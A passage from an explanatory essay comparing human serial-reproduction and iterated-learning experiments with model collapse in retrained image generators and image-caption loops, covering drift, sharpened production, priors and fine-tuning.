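The largest experiments on pictures come from Thomas Langlois, Nori Jacoby, Jordan Suchow and Thomas Griffiths, in *Serial reproduction reveals the geometry of visuospatial representations* (2021). They ran 85 experiments with 9,202 people online. In the main task, a participant saw a dot on a grey-scale picture for one second. The picture disappeared for a second and came back without the dot, and the participant marked where the dot had been. The next person saw the dot at the marked position. Each chain had 20 steps, and each experiment had an average of 465 chains. The pictures were simple shapes, such as a triangle, and photographs,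 such as one of a lighthouse.

The dots started spread evenly at random. On the simple shapes, their distribution did not differ significantly from an even spread after one step, but it did from the second step on. By about the twentieth step, the dots had gathered into clusters that further steps barely changed. On the shapes, these clusters lay near edges and corners and were more numerous than earlier research had suggested. The photographs produced more complicated patterns.

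So the positions became less varied, but several clusters survived on each picture, and each cluster kept some width. An older model of spatial memory makes it easy to see why:

remembered position = w × actual position + (1 − w) × landmark + noise

The landmark is the place toward which people's memory is biased, and w is a number between 0 and 1. If w is 0.8, each step leaves 80 per cent of the average distance to the landmark, and about 1 per cent remains after 20 steps. Every participant also adds a new random error, so the dots settle into a cloud about 1.7 times as wide as the error in a single reproduction. When a picture has several landmarks, a dot usually moves toward one nearby.

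This is a loss of variation between chains. Each chain carries only one dot, so no generation of a chain contains a set of pictures whose variety could shrink.

The traditional explanation is roughly that people expect dots to be near corners. It assumes that people perceive all positions equally precisely and correct a blurred impression toward the likelier places. If so, people should find it harder to tell two neighbouring dots apart near a landmark, because they would remember both as closer to it.

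Langlois and colleagues tested this with a separate group of people. Participants saw a dot twice on the same picture, either in the same place or six pixels away, and judged whether it had moved. They were more accurate near the landmarks, the opposite of what the traditional explanation predicts. For the photographs, the correlation between cluster density and accuracy averaged 0.82 after a correction for measurement noise.

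The researchers therefore propose that the visual system encodes some parts of a picture in finer detail than others. On a map scaled to perception, those parts would take up more room, as the hands do on the brain's map of the body. A prior that is even on that map will be uneven on the actual picture, with the highest density where perception is most precise. A cluster would then mark a well-encoded place, even if people don't think dots are especially common there.

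Neighbouring dots moved in nearly the same direction 2.8 times as often as chance would produce, so people's errors were systematic as well as uneven. This is evidence against an even simpler explanation, in which dots wander out of places where people make large random errors and linger where the errors are small, without any bias toward the landmarks.

Both the traditional model and the new one fitted the chains well. Only the second experiment, on telling dots apart, could distinguish between them. This is a serious problem for inferring a learner's expectations from the end of a chain, because quite different mechanisms can produce the same clusters.

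Knowledge still plays some part. When the researchers faded out half of a face, dots also gathered around where the missing eye belonged. When people had 200 milliseconds to look instead of a full second, their dots formed simpler patterns, but a longer delay before the answer made no significant difference. The "prior" that such a chain reveals therefore depends on the task and its conditions as well as the person.

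### Whether people share a prior

The theorem assumes that all learners have the same prior. Langlois and colleagues checked this for one shape and one photograph by running chains in which a single person supplied every step. The clusters resembled those from the mixed chains but were noisier. The researchers note that people could still differ in how strongly each landmark attracts them, and that the mixed chains cannot show this.

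*Homogeneity of Memory Errors in Abstract Visual Pattern Recall* (Badham, Atkin and Castro, 2019) gives more reason for doubt. Participants memorised four-by-four grids with eight black and eight white squares. Some grids were random, and others were a previous participant's imperfect attempt to recall a random grid. If people's errors move patterns toward a shared prior, the recalled grids should be easier to remember than the random ones, even after a single generation.

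In the first experiment, which had 32 participants, people recalled 76 per cent of the squares correctly after a 15-second distraction when the grid came from someone's memory, compared with 67 per cent when it was random. (Guessing would get about half right.) Those figures are averages over grids. When the researchers averaged over participants instead, they found no significant difference. They also had to discard 69 per cent of the trials with recalled grids, because the previous person had remembered the original perfectly.

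The second experiment avoided that problem by using only imperfect recalls, and tested 36 new people. The advantage was no longer significant under either analysis. Badham and colleagues conclude that the first result may have been a false positive.

After the delay, one person's mistakes on different grids resembled each other more than the original grids could explain, but different people's mistakes did not. People seem to have had their own guessing habits, which may have formed during the experiment from the first random grids they saw. A chain through several such people would have no single prior to converge to.

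This experiment covers only one generation, and a small shared bias could take several generations to become visible. Badham and colleagues expect that longer chains would produce more memorable patterns. They cite an experiment by Tamariz and Kirby in which abstract drawings came to resemble letters over several generations.

An older study suggests that the outcome of a chain can depend on the kind of people in it. According to Wagoner, Paul in 1959 sorted participants into "importers", who added material to make a story hang together, and "skeletonizers", who stripped it down. Paul then ran chains of only one type, and the type predicted the direction in which the story changed.

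### Measuring the prior separately

*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing* (2026) lists visual memory and musical rhythm among the areas where researchers have used serial reproduction to estimate an unknown prior. The method is reasonable if chains do converge to the prior, but its results cannot count as evidence that they do. Testing the convergence theorem requires measuring people's expectations in some other way.

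*Revealing Priors on Category Structures Through Iterated Learning* (Griffiths, Christian and Kalish, 2006) used categories whose difficulty psychologists had measured decades earlier. Participants saw cartoon amoebae whose nuclei were round or square, black or white, and large or small. A "species" consisted of four of the eight possible amoebae. Some species followed a simple rule, such as "all the black ones". In the hardest kind, no two members shared more than one feature.

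A participant saw two members of a species and chose one of the 15 species that could contain both. The computer then drew two new members from the chosen species for a later trial, so each participant formed a chain with their own earlier answers. Every participant completed six ten-step chains, each starting from a different kind of species.

The researchers used people's choices to estimate a prior of 0.69 for species with a one-feature rule, 0.14 for those that need two features, and about 0.18 for the other four kinds together. They then calculated how often each kind should appear at each step of the chains, and these proportions correlated with the actual ones at 0.997. One-feature species soon dominated wherever the chains started, but the other kinds kept appearing at lower rates.

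The agreement is impressive, but the estimate of the prior came partly from the choices in the chains themselves, so it was not fully independent. The analysis also left out 48 of the 117 participants, whom the model classified as probably answering at random. The order of difficulty from earlier research is a more independent check. It mostly matches, but the hardest kind of species was more popular than its difficulty would suggest.

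A cleaner solution is to teach people a prior. Xu and Griffiths (2010) did this with imaginary fish in *A rational analysis of the effects of memory biases on serial reproduction*. As Badham and colleagues describe the experiment, participants first learned the typical sizes of the fish in a sorting task, then saw a fish very briefly and reproduced its size for the next person. Each group's chains converged to the sizes that group had learned. Similarly, *The ROCK Tool* describes an experiment in which people learned an artificial structure, and the same structure was recovered from the final answers in chains of recall.

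These are the best tests of convergence in people, because the experimenters knew in advance what the chains should converge to. They are also the least like drawing, because a fish's size is a single number and participants had learned what sizes to expect shortly before.

### Short chains and simple items

Chains of people are short because every step needs another participant. *Sequence Memory Constraints Give Rise to Language-Like Structure through Iterated Learning*, which used eight chains of people recalling strings of letters, describes ten generations as established practice. Ten generations are enough when each learner changes the material a lot. But if each learner keeps 90 per cent of the distance from the prior, about a third of the original distance remains after ten generations, and the chain may appear to have settled somewhere other than the prior.

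Researchers can partly compensate for short chains by running more of them. For example, *Comparing Abstraction in Humans and Large Language Models Using Multimodal Serial Reproduction* (2024) collected 100 ten-step chains of visual patterns from 348 people. More chains make estimates of the tenth generation more accurate, but researchers still can't tell from them what the fiftieth would look like.

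Serial reproduction also works only for items simple enough for a person to reproduce completely in one trial, as *Gibbs Sampling with People* (2020) points out. Someone can put a dot back on a photograph of a lighthouse, but cannot redraw the photograph. Of the items here, Bartlett's sketches are most like an image generator's output, but the evidence from them is the weakest.

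## Reaching the prior and losing variation are different things

Under the convergence theorem, a chain ends at the learners' prior. Whether the material loses variation on the way there depends on how varied the prior and the starting material are. Chains can also lose all their variation without any influence from a prior.

In serial reproduction, each generation is one item, so the only variation is between chains. A retraining chain passes on a whole set of pictures, so there is also variation within each set, and retraining can lose either kind of variation while keeping the other.

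In a retraining chain, the learner's hypothesis is a distribution over pictures, since a trained generator makes some pictures often, others rarely and most never. The prior is therefore a distribution over distributions. One hypothesis might be that nearly all dogs look like golden retrievers, and another that dogs come in every shape and colour. If the theorem's conditions hold, generators late in a long chain will make pictures about as varied as those made by generators drawn from the prior. The pictures become less varied only if the prior favours less varied distributions than the one the chain started with. If the prior favours varied dogs, a chain that starts with only golden retrievers should gain variety.

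### Variation between chains

Xu and Griffiths, who ran the experiment with imaginary fish, also worked out how much variation such chains should end up with. Suppose each learner estimates how far a fish's width is from the typical width, and that the prior is a bell curve with a centre of 0 and a variance of 1. The learner sees one observation x, which includes a random error, also with a variance of 1. The prior and the observation are equally reliable, so the posterior is centred halfway between them, at x/2, and has a variance of 1/2. A sampling learner draws an estimate from this posterior, and a maximising learner takes x/2. The next learner sees that estimate plus a new random error.

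Let V be the variance of the estimates across many parallel chains. The observations that the next learners see have a variance of V + 1, because the error adds 1. Halving a number divides its variance by four, and sampling then adds 1/2. The variance in the next generation, V′, is therefore:

sampling: V′ = (V + 1)/4 + 1/2

maximising: V′ = (V + 1)/4

The variance stops changing when V′ equals V, which happens at 1, the variance of the prior, for sampling learners and at 1/3 for maximising learners. Giving each maximising learner more data raises this final variance only partway towards the prior's. With m observations per learner, it is m/(2m + 1), which always stays below 1/2.

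Convergence to the prior can raise variation as well as lower it. If all the sampling chains start from the same estimate, their variance rises from 0 to 0.75, 0.94 and 0.98 in three generations. If they start with a variance of 9, it falls to 3, 1.5 and 1.13.

Xu and Griffiths also considered learners who reproduce their estimate perfectly, though they still allow for error in what they see:

| How the learner chooses an estimate | How it reproduces the estimate | Variance of estimates | Variance of reproductions |
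|---|---|---|---|
| Samples | With error | 1 | 2 |
| Maximises | With error | 1/3 | 4/3 |
| Samples | Perfectly | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Maximises | Perfectly | 0 | 0 |

In the bottom row, every chain moves steadily to the centre of the prior and stays there. Xu and Griffiths thought this model was unlikely to fit people because it does not allow for random error.

The variation within a set stays constant in this example. If a learner who reproduces with error drew its fish a hundred times, the widths would have a variance of about 1 in every generation, because the model fixes the size of the error. The 2 in the top row is the sum of this variance and the variance of 1 between chains, so the pooled output of many chains has twice the variance of any single learner's output.

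### Variation within a set

An image generator has to learn how varied the pictures are, as well as what a typical one looks like. The simplest model of this replaces the pictures with numbers and the generator with a bell curve. The first curve has a variance of 1, and each later curve is fitted to n numbers drawn from the one before it.

The *maximum-likelihood estimate* of the variance is the average squared distance of the draws from their own mean. It comes out slightly too small on average, because the draws lie closer to their own mean than to the true one. The expected variance after k generations is:

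E[σ²ₖ] = (1 − 1/n)ᵏ σ²₀

With 100 draws per generation, the factor is 0.99, and about 37 per cent of the variance is left after 100 generations.

The mean also shifts each generation by a random amount with variance σ²/n, which equals the drop in the curve's expected variance. Across many parallel chains, the variance lost within chains therefore becomes variance between them. After 100 generations, the average variance within a chain is 0.37 and the variance between the chains' means is 0.63, so the total is still 1. The numbers within each chain grow more alike, but the pooled numbers from all the chains stay as spread out as they were at the start.

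Statisticians usually correct the variance estimate by dividing by n − 1 instead of n. The expected variance then stays constant across generations, but Alemohammad and colleagues prove that the variance still goes to zero with probability 1.

These two facts are compatible because each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor. Suppose the factor were either 1.5 or 0.5, with equal probability. Its average is 1, but a chain that gets one of each is left with 0.75 of its variance. Over many generations, nearly every chain loses variance, while a few chains with very large variances keep the average at its starting value. With 100 draws per generation and the corrected estimate, the median chain has about 36 per cent of its variance after 100 generations and 0.004 per cent after 1,000. Without the correction, the median after 100 generations is about 13 per cent, while the average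 is 37 per cent.

Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, ran 25 such chains with 100 draws per generation. The spread went to zero in every chain, but the means settled at different values. They also proved that the number of generations needed for collapse grows roughly in proportion to the number of draws per generation. They conclude that collapse could be very slow for models trained on large data sets, if the training is close to statistically optimal.

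*Context Collapse* finds that the variance need not vanish if the number of draws grows fast enough or if earlier data stay in the training set. For example, a chain that starts with 100 draws and doubles the number every generation loses only about 2 per cent of its expected variance, however long it runs. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) gives a criterion for when the loop avoids collapse even as the share of real data approaches zero.

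The collapse of the bell curve is not convergence to a prior, because the fit uses only the data and has no prior. Assuming a flat prior over all possible variances would not help, since its probabilities cannot add up to 1. A curve with zero variance produces identical numbers, so every later curve also has zero variance. Griffiths and Kalish call such a state a *sink*, and it violates their theorem's condition that a chain cannot get stuck. Here there is a separate sink for every possible value of the mean.

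A learner with a *proper* prior on the variance, one whose probabilities do add up to 1, behaves differently. Suppose it knows that the mean is 0 and expects a variance of about 1, with as much confidence as if it had already seen ten numbers. (In technical terms, the prior is a scaled inverse chi-squared distribution with 10 degrees of freedom and a scale of 0.8, which has a mean of 1.) If the previous learner's variance was v, and this learner sees 100 draws and samples from its posterior, the expected value of the next variance is:

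E[v′] = (8 + 100v)/108

The 8 comes from the prior and the 100v from the data. If v is 1, the expected variance stays at 1. If v has fallen to 0.01, the next variance will average 0.083, and even if the data were all identical, it would average 0.074. On average, each generation closes about 7 per cent of the gap between the variance and 1. The variance can no longer get stuck at zero, and over a long run it follows the prior, as the theorem implies. A maximising learner with the same prior ends lower, averaging about 0.67, but it cannot collapse either, because its estimate never falls below 0.07.

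If the prior had a mean of 0.1 instead, the chain would lose about 90 per cent of its starting variance, which is the kind of loss described in the proposed argument about image generators. Over a limited number of generations, this could look the same as the collapse of a learner without a prior. An experimenter could tell them apart by restarting each chain from numbers with a variance of 0.01. The variance would usually shrink further without a prior, but with this prior it would rise toward 0.1.

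### Random copying

Variation can disappear even when a learner estimates nothing and only copies. Suppose a set contains ten pictures of brown dogs and ten of white dogs. To make the next generation, the learner copies a picture chosen at random from the set, puts the original back, and repeats this until it has twenty copies.

A convenient measure of variety is H, the probability that two random picks from a set differ in colour, where the same picture may come up twice. It starts at 0.5. In the next generation, there is a 1 in 20 chance that both picks are the same picture, in which case they cannot differ. Otherwise they are copies of two independent picks from the previous set, which differ with probability H. So:

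H′ = (1 − 1/20)H = 0.95H

H falls to about 0.30 after ten generations, 0.18 after twenty and 0.003 after a hundred. Eventually all the dogs are the same colour, and copying cannot bring the other colour back. The chance that brown takes over equals its starting share, so half the chains end with only brown dogs and half with only white ones. As with the bell curve, variation between chains has replaced variation within sets.

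Population geneticists call this process *Wright-Fisher drift*. In their version, the colours are variants of a gene and each set is a generation of a finite population. In *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, Gilestro (2026) points out that a learner that simply adopts the frequencies in its sample reproduces the Wright-Fisher process exactly. He then measures how far trained networks depart from it.

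Gilestro found that networks that generate sequences lost diversity more slowly than drift predicts, because they spread some probability onto items they had never seen, though they also kept producing spurious variants. An image generator, a variational autoencoder trained on handwritten digits, lost diversity faster than drift predicts because it concentrated on its most common kinds of image. Without real data, it went from thirty kinds to one within fifteen generations. Drift is therefore a baseline for the speed of collapse, and a network's tendencies can make collapse faster or slower.

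Drift affects rare variants most. Ventura, Plotkin and Roberts (2022) use this to help explain why rare words are more likely to become regular. Learners hear fewer examples of a rare word, so chance has more influence on which form they hear. Suresh and colleagues calculate that a word occurring λ times in the original data has a probability of at least 1 − e^(−λ/k) of surviving k generations of resampling. For ten generations, this minimum is 63 per cent for a word that occurred ten times and about 10 per cent for a word that occurred once.

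The loss of rare pictures therefore does not show that a chain is converging to its prior. Guo and colleagues, who defend the comparison with iterated learning for language models, accept that any sampling process loses rare items. For more specific evidence, they look at the order and rate at which items disappear, and at features that first increase and then decline.

### When learners expect variety

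Random copying and convergence to a prior are closely related. In *The evolution of frequency distributions*, Reali and Griffiths (2009) studied learners who hear two competing words for the same object. Each learner hears the object named N times, x of them with the first word, and estimates how often that word should occur. The learner's prior for this frequency is a Beta distribution with a single parameter, α, and it treats both words alike.

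If α is below 2, the prior is U-shaped, so the learner expects one word to be much more common than the other. If α is above 2, the prior is bell-shaped, so the learner expects both words to be about equally common. If α is exactly 2, the learner considers every split between the two words equally likely.

A chain of sampling learners converges to this prior. If the prior is strongly U-shaped, one word nearly takes over in each chain, but the dominant word varies between chains. If the prior is strongly bell-shaped, both words survive in every chain.

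Maximising learners in this model estimate the share of the first word as:

(x + α/2)/(N + α)

This is a weighted average of the share the learner heard, x/N, and an even split. A learner who speaks according to this estimate in effect repeats a randomly chosen use from the data or, with probability α/(N + α), picks either of the two words at random. Geneticists would call picking a word this second way *mutation*. Reali and Griffiths proved that the maximising chain is equivalent to Wright-Fisher drift with mutation. Mutation can bring back a word that has dropped out, but when α is zero, only random copying is left.

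*Words as alleles* (2010) used the equivalence to show how languages would change if no word had an advantage over its rivals. Drift alone could account for the S-shaped curve by which new forms spread, the distribution of word frequencies, and the relation between a word's frequency and its chance of dying out.

Their approximation gives a U-shaped long-run outcome for maximising learners only if α is below N/(N − 1). With ten observations, that threshold is about 1.11, whereas the prior itself is U-shaped whenever α is below 2. Learners with an α of 1.5 therefore expect one word to dominate, but their chains mostly keep both words in use. Maximising exaggerated learners' preferences in the simulations of whole languages by Dowman and colleagues. Here it weakens the preference for one dominant word, because the estimate averages over the U-shaped prior, which pulls it toward the middle.

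Reali and Griffiths then tested people, first teaching 30 students made-up words for six moving objects. Each object appeared ten times, and for most objects the students heard two words in a fixed proportion, such as three to seven. When the students later chose a word for each object ten times, they reproduced the proportions quite closely on average. When they had heard a word four times out of ten, for example, they chose it 4.7 times. Only six students used a single word for every object.

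When the same task ran in ten chains of five people, everyone used only one word for each object by the fourth generation. A preference that was almost invisible in single learners had removed all the variation. The sampling model fitted the results better than the maximising one, with an estimated α of about 0.05, which gives an extremely U-shaped prior.

Drift alone would be too slow to explain this. With ten random draws per generation, H should keep about 66 per cent of its starting value after four generations. Even under the best-fitting sampling model, it should keep roughly half, so people regularised faster than the model predicts. They learned words for six objects together, and one object had only one word from the start, so they may have inferred that the whole language was predictable. A reviewer of the paper raised a similar possibility.

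Another experiment used the same chain design for coin flips. Ten new chains began with nine heads and one tail, or the reverse. The experimenter arranged this by secretly switching to a two-headed or two-tailed coin. After watching ten flips, each participant predicted ten more, and the next participant saw flips in those proportions. In nine of the ten chains, the predictions moved toward an even split, and the estimated α was 8.8. For a chain that goes from nine-to-one to five-to-five, H rises from 0.18 to 0.5.

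In the tenth chain, the first person predicted ten tails after seeing nine, and everyone after them also predicted extreme proportions. Reali and Griffiths suggest that people in this chain concluded the coin was unfair. A prior that combined a strong expectation of fair coins with a 5 per cent chance of something else fitted the ten chains better than a single bell-shaped prior.

These experiments are the best evidence that the prior determines what happens to variation within a set. The learners were similar and the amount of data was the same, yet variety vanished in the word task and increased in the coin task. Each experiment had only ten chains, but the difference between them is too large to be due to chance. Whether an image generator loses variety would then depend on whether its prior is more like people's expectations about words or about coins.

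### Passing on only the most typical items

So far the learners have either sampled from the whole distribution they learned or reproduced a single estimate. They might instead leave out their least typical items or produce typical ones too often. This *sharpened production* violates the theorem's condition that learners produce data faithfully.

If each generation in the bell curve example discards the 10 per cent of its numbers furthest from the mean, the rest have about 62 per cent of the original variance. The next learner fits a new curve to the remaining numbers and does the same, so after five generations about 9 per cent of the variance is left.

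The same thing happens with separate categories. A common way to sharpen a generator's output is to lower its *temperature*, which raises every probability to a power above 1 and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the power is 2. If 60 per cent of the dogs in a set are brown and the rest are white, the brown share grows to 69, 84 and then 96 per cent over three generations. This calculation involves no sampling error and no prior; brown gains share because it was already the most common colour.

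Alemohammad and colleagues model sharpening of a bell curve by multiplying its variance by a number λ before each round of draws. With λ at 0.8 and the corrected estimate, the expected variance falls to about 11 per cent of its starting value in ten generations. As the draws become more alike, the mean also stops drifting. Sharpening can therefore keep the output close to where it began while removing most of its variety. The researchers went on to test this trade-off in image generators. A guidance scale above 1 sharpens the output in a similar way.

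A learner's prior can limit the loss of variation but not prevent it. If λ were 0.8, the learner who expected a variance of 1 and applied that expectation to 100 draws would produce a chain whose variance settled at an average of about 0.29. The average would never reach zero, because the prior keeps adding some variance back. But the chain would end with far less variety than the learner expects, so its end point would be a poor estimate of the prior.

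Sharpening builds up over the generations because the learner doesn't correct for it. If λ were known to be 0.8, the learner could divide its estimate by 0.8. In a chain of sampling learners, the hypotheses would then follow the prior again, and the output would be narrower by a fixed factor without narrowing further each generation. Ordinary training of an image generator makes no such correction and fits the pictures as if they were a fair sample.

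This complicates the evidence from language models. Guo and colleagues generated text at a default temperature of 0.8 and restricted each word choice to the most probable words, which together made up 95 per cent of the probability. They describe a lower temperature as a tighter bottleneck, but a bottleneck limits how much data passes to the next generation, while temperature changes which data the model produces. Some of the narrowing in their experiments could therefore come from the temperature setting rather than the model's prior.

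Gilestro's autoencoder concentrated on common images, so a chain can sharpen even if nobody lowers the temperature. Adding a temperature to random copying was enough to imitate this network, and adding mutation toward a prior imitated the networks that spread their probability too widely.

If only one of these mechanisms is at work, an experimenter can look for the following differences:

| | Convergence to the prior, with sampling learners | Drift | Sharpened production |
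|---|---|---|---|
| The chain starts with less variety than the prior | Variety increases | Variety falls further | Variety falls further |
| Each generation passes on more pictures | Slower change, same end point | Slower loss | Almost the same speed |
| Several chains start from the same pictures | End points differ as much as the prior allows | Chains move apart | Chains stay close together |

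A retraining chain can combine all of these, but they act at very different speeds. With 1,000 draws per generation, drift removes about half a per cent of the bell curve's expected variance in five generations, while discarding the least typical tenth each time removes about 91 per cent. A neural network fits its data less efficiently than the bell-curve formula assumes, so it may lose variety faster than this drift estimate. Still, finite samples alone are unlikely to explain why a chain that passes on thousands of pictures loses much of its variety in a few rounds.

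## What the prior of an image generator could be

The training objective of a diffusion model contains no prior. It measures only how well the network predicts the noise added to its training pictures. In *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, Marion and Wu (2026) explain that a network with the lowest possible error would produce near-copies of those pictures. A chain of such networks would lose variety through drift alone, as the randomly copied brown and white dogs did.

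Real generators mostly make new pictures, so something besides the objective must shape them. Whatever that is comes closest to a prior, and it depends on where each generation's training starts:

| Each generation starts from | What carries over besides the pictures | Nearest human equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | The network's design and the training method | Newcomers who have never seen a picture |
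| The same base model | Those, and the base model's weights | New people who all share one background |
| The previous generation's model | Those, and all that earlier generations learned | One person who keeps learning from their own work |

### Training from scratch

*A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) uses chains that train models from scratch, and so do two of the experiments in *A Markovian View of Iterative-Feedback Loops in Image Generative Models* (Vats, Crandall and Goree, 2026). A network with random weights has no bias toward particular subjects, such as lighthouses or golden retrievers. Its only biases come from its design and the way it learns.

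Marion and Wu describe three kinds of proposed explanation for why such networks do not simply copy their training pictures. The network may be too small to store them. Training may never reach the copying solution, because it stops early or moves in steps too large to settle there. The network's design may also help prevent copying, since a convolutional network processes small patches in the same way wherever they appear. They think early stopping is the main reason. The training time before copying begins grows in proportion to the number of pictures, so nobody trains long enough on a large collection for copying to start. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025) found this relationship in experiments and in a simplified mathematical model.

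This prior differs from the one in the convergence theorem, where P(h) stays the same however much data the learner sees and has more weight when there is less data. Training the network on fewer pictures for the same length of time brings it closer to copying them, which gives the data more weight.

The network's tendencies also change during training. In one of Marion and Wu's runs, with 2,048 small pictures, the distance between the generated and the real pictures fell, rose and fell again, though they did not see this pattern in similar experiments on ImageNet. If training in that run had stopped a little earlier or later, the network would have passed quite different pictures down a chain.

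The program that generates the pictures can add a tendency of its own. It usually stops just before it has removed all the noise, because the network's estimates become unstable at that point. Every picture therefore keeps a trace of noise, which the next network learns as part of the picture. Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models*, worked out where this leads if the networks are otherwise perfect. Without any real pictures in the mix, one generation has the same effect as turning every picture x into:

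x′ = e^(−t/2) x + √(1 − e^(−t)) z

Here z is fresh random noise, and t measures how early the program stops. If t is 0.01, about 90 per cent of the original signal remains after 20 generations and 61 per cent after 100. Finer structure, such as the separation between different kinds of picture, fades sooner. In the mathematical expansion that Khelifa and colleagues use, features of degree 10 would fall to 37 per cent after 20 generations.

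Khelifa and colleagues prove that if every round includes some fresh real pictures, the chain converges to a single limiting distribution. As the share of fresh pictures goes to zero, that limit becomes plain noise. A chain can therefore reach the same result regardless of its starting pictures, even though no learner had a prior favoring that result. Noise has high variance, so such a chain would lose quality without the narrowing that the proposed argument predicts. Some programs remove the remaining noise at the end, which probably weakens the effect. The noise also stops accumulating if each generation's program stops closer to zero than the last.

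### Starting from a pretrained model

Fine-tuning starts from weights already trained on an enormous number of pictures. *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes* (Grant, Finn, Griffiths and colleagues, 2018) gives a mathematical reason to treat these weights as a prior. A few steps of gradient descent improve the fit to the new data without moving the weights far from where they began. In linear regression, the result is exactly the most probable weights given the new data and a bell-shaped prior centred on the starting weights.

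A model with a single weight shows what this means for a chain. Let θ be the starting weight, φ* the weight that fits the new data best, and a the share of the remaining distance that each step covers. After k steps, the weight is:

φ = rθ + (1 − r)φ*, with r = (1 − a)ᵏ

If a is 0.1 and there are ten steps, r is 0.35, so the starting weight contributes 35 per cent of the answer and the data contribute the rest.

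Suppose that every generation starts from the same base model and trains on many pictures from the generation before. The best-fitting weight is then the previous generation's weight, and each generation moves 35 per cent of the way back to θ. After five generations, about 12 per cent of the original distance is left. A chain that began with Pokémon drawings would gradually return to the pictures that the base model makes for the same captions.

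If each generation starts from the previous model instead, it already has the weight that best fits its data, and only errors can move it. Suppose that sampling a limited number of pictures shifts the best-fitting weight by a random amount with variance s². The variance of the chain's position then grows by about 0.42s² per generation, without limit. With a fixed base model, the same errors produce a variance that levels off at about 0.74s². Fine-tuning the previous model breaks the theorem's condition that all learners have the same prior, because the prior changes with each generation.

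Grant and colleagues make a weaker claim about nonlinear networks, such as image generators. A few training steps still give a most probable answer under some implied prior, but it may be the most probable only among similar answers. The strength of this prior also depends on how many training steps the experimenter chooses. In the one-weight model, the base model's contribution is 59 per cent after five steps and half a per cent after fifty.

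Each set of weights is a different generator, so a bell curve over weights is a distribution over generators, centred on the base model. The third premise of the proposed argument is easier to check for a chain that keeps returning to the base model, because it requires that model's pictures for the chain's captions to be less varied than the pictures the chain started with. A guidance scale above 1 would make the chain's pictures even less varied.

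### Why a trained network is not a sampling learner

In a chain of sampling learners, both the hypotheses and the data are random draws. An image generator also draws its pictures at random, but its training produces a single set of weights and is not designed to sample those weights from a posterior.

Training does involve some chance, because each step uses only a few of the pictures, which makes the weights jitter. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) explains that ordinary training gradually shrinks its steps and settles at an optimum. If the steps stay the same size, the weights keep moving around the optimum, and with the right settings their positions approximate draws from the posterior.

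Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, found a closer resemblance, concluding that SGD is almost a Bayesian sampler. They compared how often training arrived at a particular function with that function's probability under a Bayesian posterior. The posterior was the main influence, and settings such as the learning rate made smaller differences.

That result is hard to apply to retraining chains. It concerns functions that fit all the training data perfectly, and a diffusion model that did this would copy its training images. The Bayesian side of the comparison also relies on networks with randomly chosen weights, whereas a chain that retrains the same base model each generation always starts from the same weights.

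Diffusion models also seem to agree with each other too closely to be independent draws from a broad posterior. According to *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026), models with different designs and training procedures turn the same starting noise into nearly the same picture, as long as generation adds no further randomness. A very narrow posterior could also explain the agreement, but then sampling and maximising would hardly differ. Either way, training an image generator looks more like maximising, and the exact theorem is only a rough guide to where a retraining chain ends.

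### A loop of pictures and captions

A frozen-model loop is the nearest machine counterpart of serial reproduction, because one item at a time passes through "participants" who never learn anything.

*Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, by Arend Hintze, Frida Proschinger Åström and Jory Schossau (2025), describes a loop of two models. Stable Diffusion XL, a later version of the generator in Yoon and colleagues' chain, generated an image from a text prompt. LLaVA, a language model that also accepts images, described the result in at most 50 words, and that description became the next prompt. One run began with a prime minister poring over strategy documents, moved to people reading in a library, and ended with a luxurious red room.

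The researchers used a search program to find 100 starting prompts that differed as much as possible. They ran each prompt for 100 steps at seven captioner temperatures, from 0.1 to 1.3, for a total of 700 runs. By the end, the captions had little to do with the starting prompts. Many runs ended at similar scenes, such as stormy lighthouses, Gothic cathedrals and palatial rooms, which the researchers call "visual elevator music".

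The experiment involved no retraining, so it is not a case of model collapse. Its loops became more like one another, as the chains of remembered dots did.

The best-known figure from the paper is 12, the number of motifs. The researchers obtained it by sorting all 700 final captions into clusters and choosing the number beyond which more clusters improved the fit only slightly. When they did the same with the 100 captions from each temperature, they got 14 to 20. The full set cannot contain fewer motifs than one of its parts, so these counts reflect the clustering method more than the number of end points. Some of the 12 clusters are also very broad, such as "sports and action imagery" and "domestic scenes and food imagery".

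In a further test, Hintze and colleagues combined four image generators with four captioners and ran each of the 16 pairs 40 times. They measured how much the content changed from one step to the next. The choice of captioner explained 13.6 per cent of the variance in this drift, and the choice of generator 0.2 per cent, which was not statistically significant. Their interaction explained another 0.8 per cent. The remaining variance, about 85 per cent, came from differences between runs of the same pair.

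So if the loop reveals any model's tendencies, they are mostly the captioner's. This conclusion is tentative, because the researchers measured how fast the content changed, not which motifs it reached. The generators may also have been too similar to make much difference, since one of them, SSD-1B, is a compressed version of Stable Diffusion XL. In the main experiment, the instructions probably also had an influence, because they told LLaVA to describe each picture "in vivid, artistic terms", which could push ordinary scenes toward dramatic ones such as a stormy lighthouse.

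### Did diversity collapse entirely?

Hintze and colleagues compare their loops with human cultural transmission and conclude that in the loops "diversity collapses entirely". The experiment does not support such a strong contrast, because it had no human comparison group and the end points still included food, cathedrals, villages and sport. The captions also kept changing. After about 20 steps, the difference between consecutive captions levelled off at about 0.13 at low temperatures and 0.22 at high ones, on a scale where 0 means the same content.

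The researchers acknowledge that the 50-word limit may also have strengthened the convergence. They tried longer descriptions but could not compare them fairly, because their similarity measure behaves differently for longer texts. In a few runs of 1,000 steps, the picture from step 100 seemed to keep coming back, but they also report that longer runs occasionally jumped from one motif to another. They did not study this systematically.

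Chains of people can also converge more than these loops did. On the bar task, 28 of 32 chains ended on the same straight line. This task is much simpler than describing a picture, but the result does not suggest that chains of people generally preserve diversity that machines lose.

Text-only loops also give mixed results. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models asked to paraphrase a text repeatedly settled into a few versions that recurred at fixed intervals. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026), where models chose words partly at random, some chains entered short cycles while others kept drifting. A loop stuck in a cycle violates the theorem's condition that a chain can always move on, so its output may always depend on the starting text.

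### What the captions leave out

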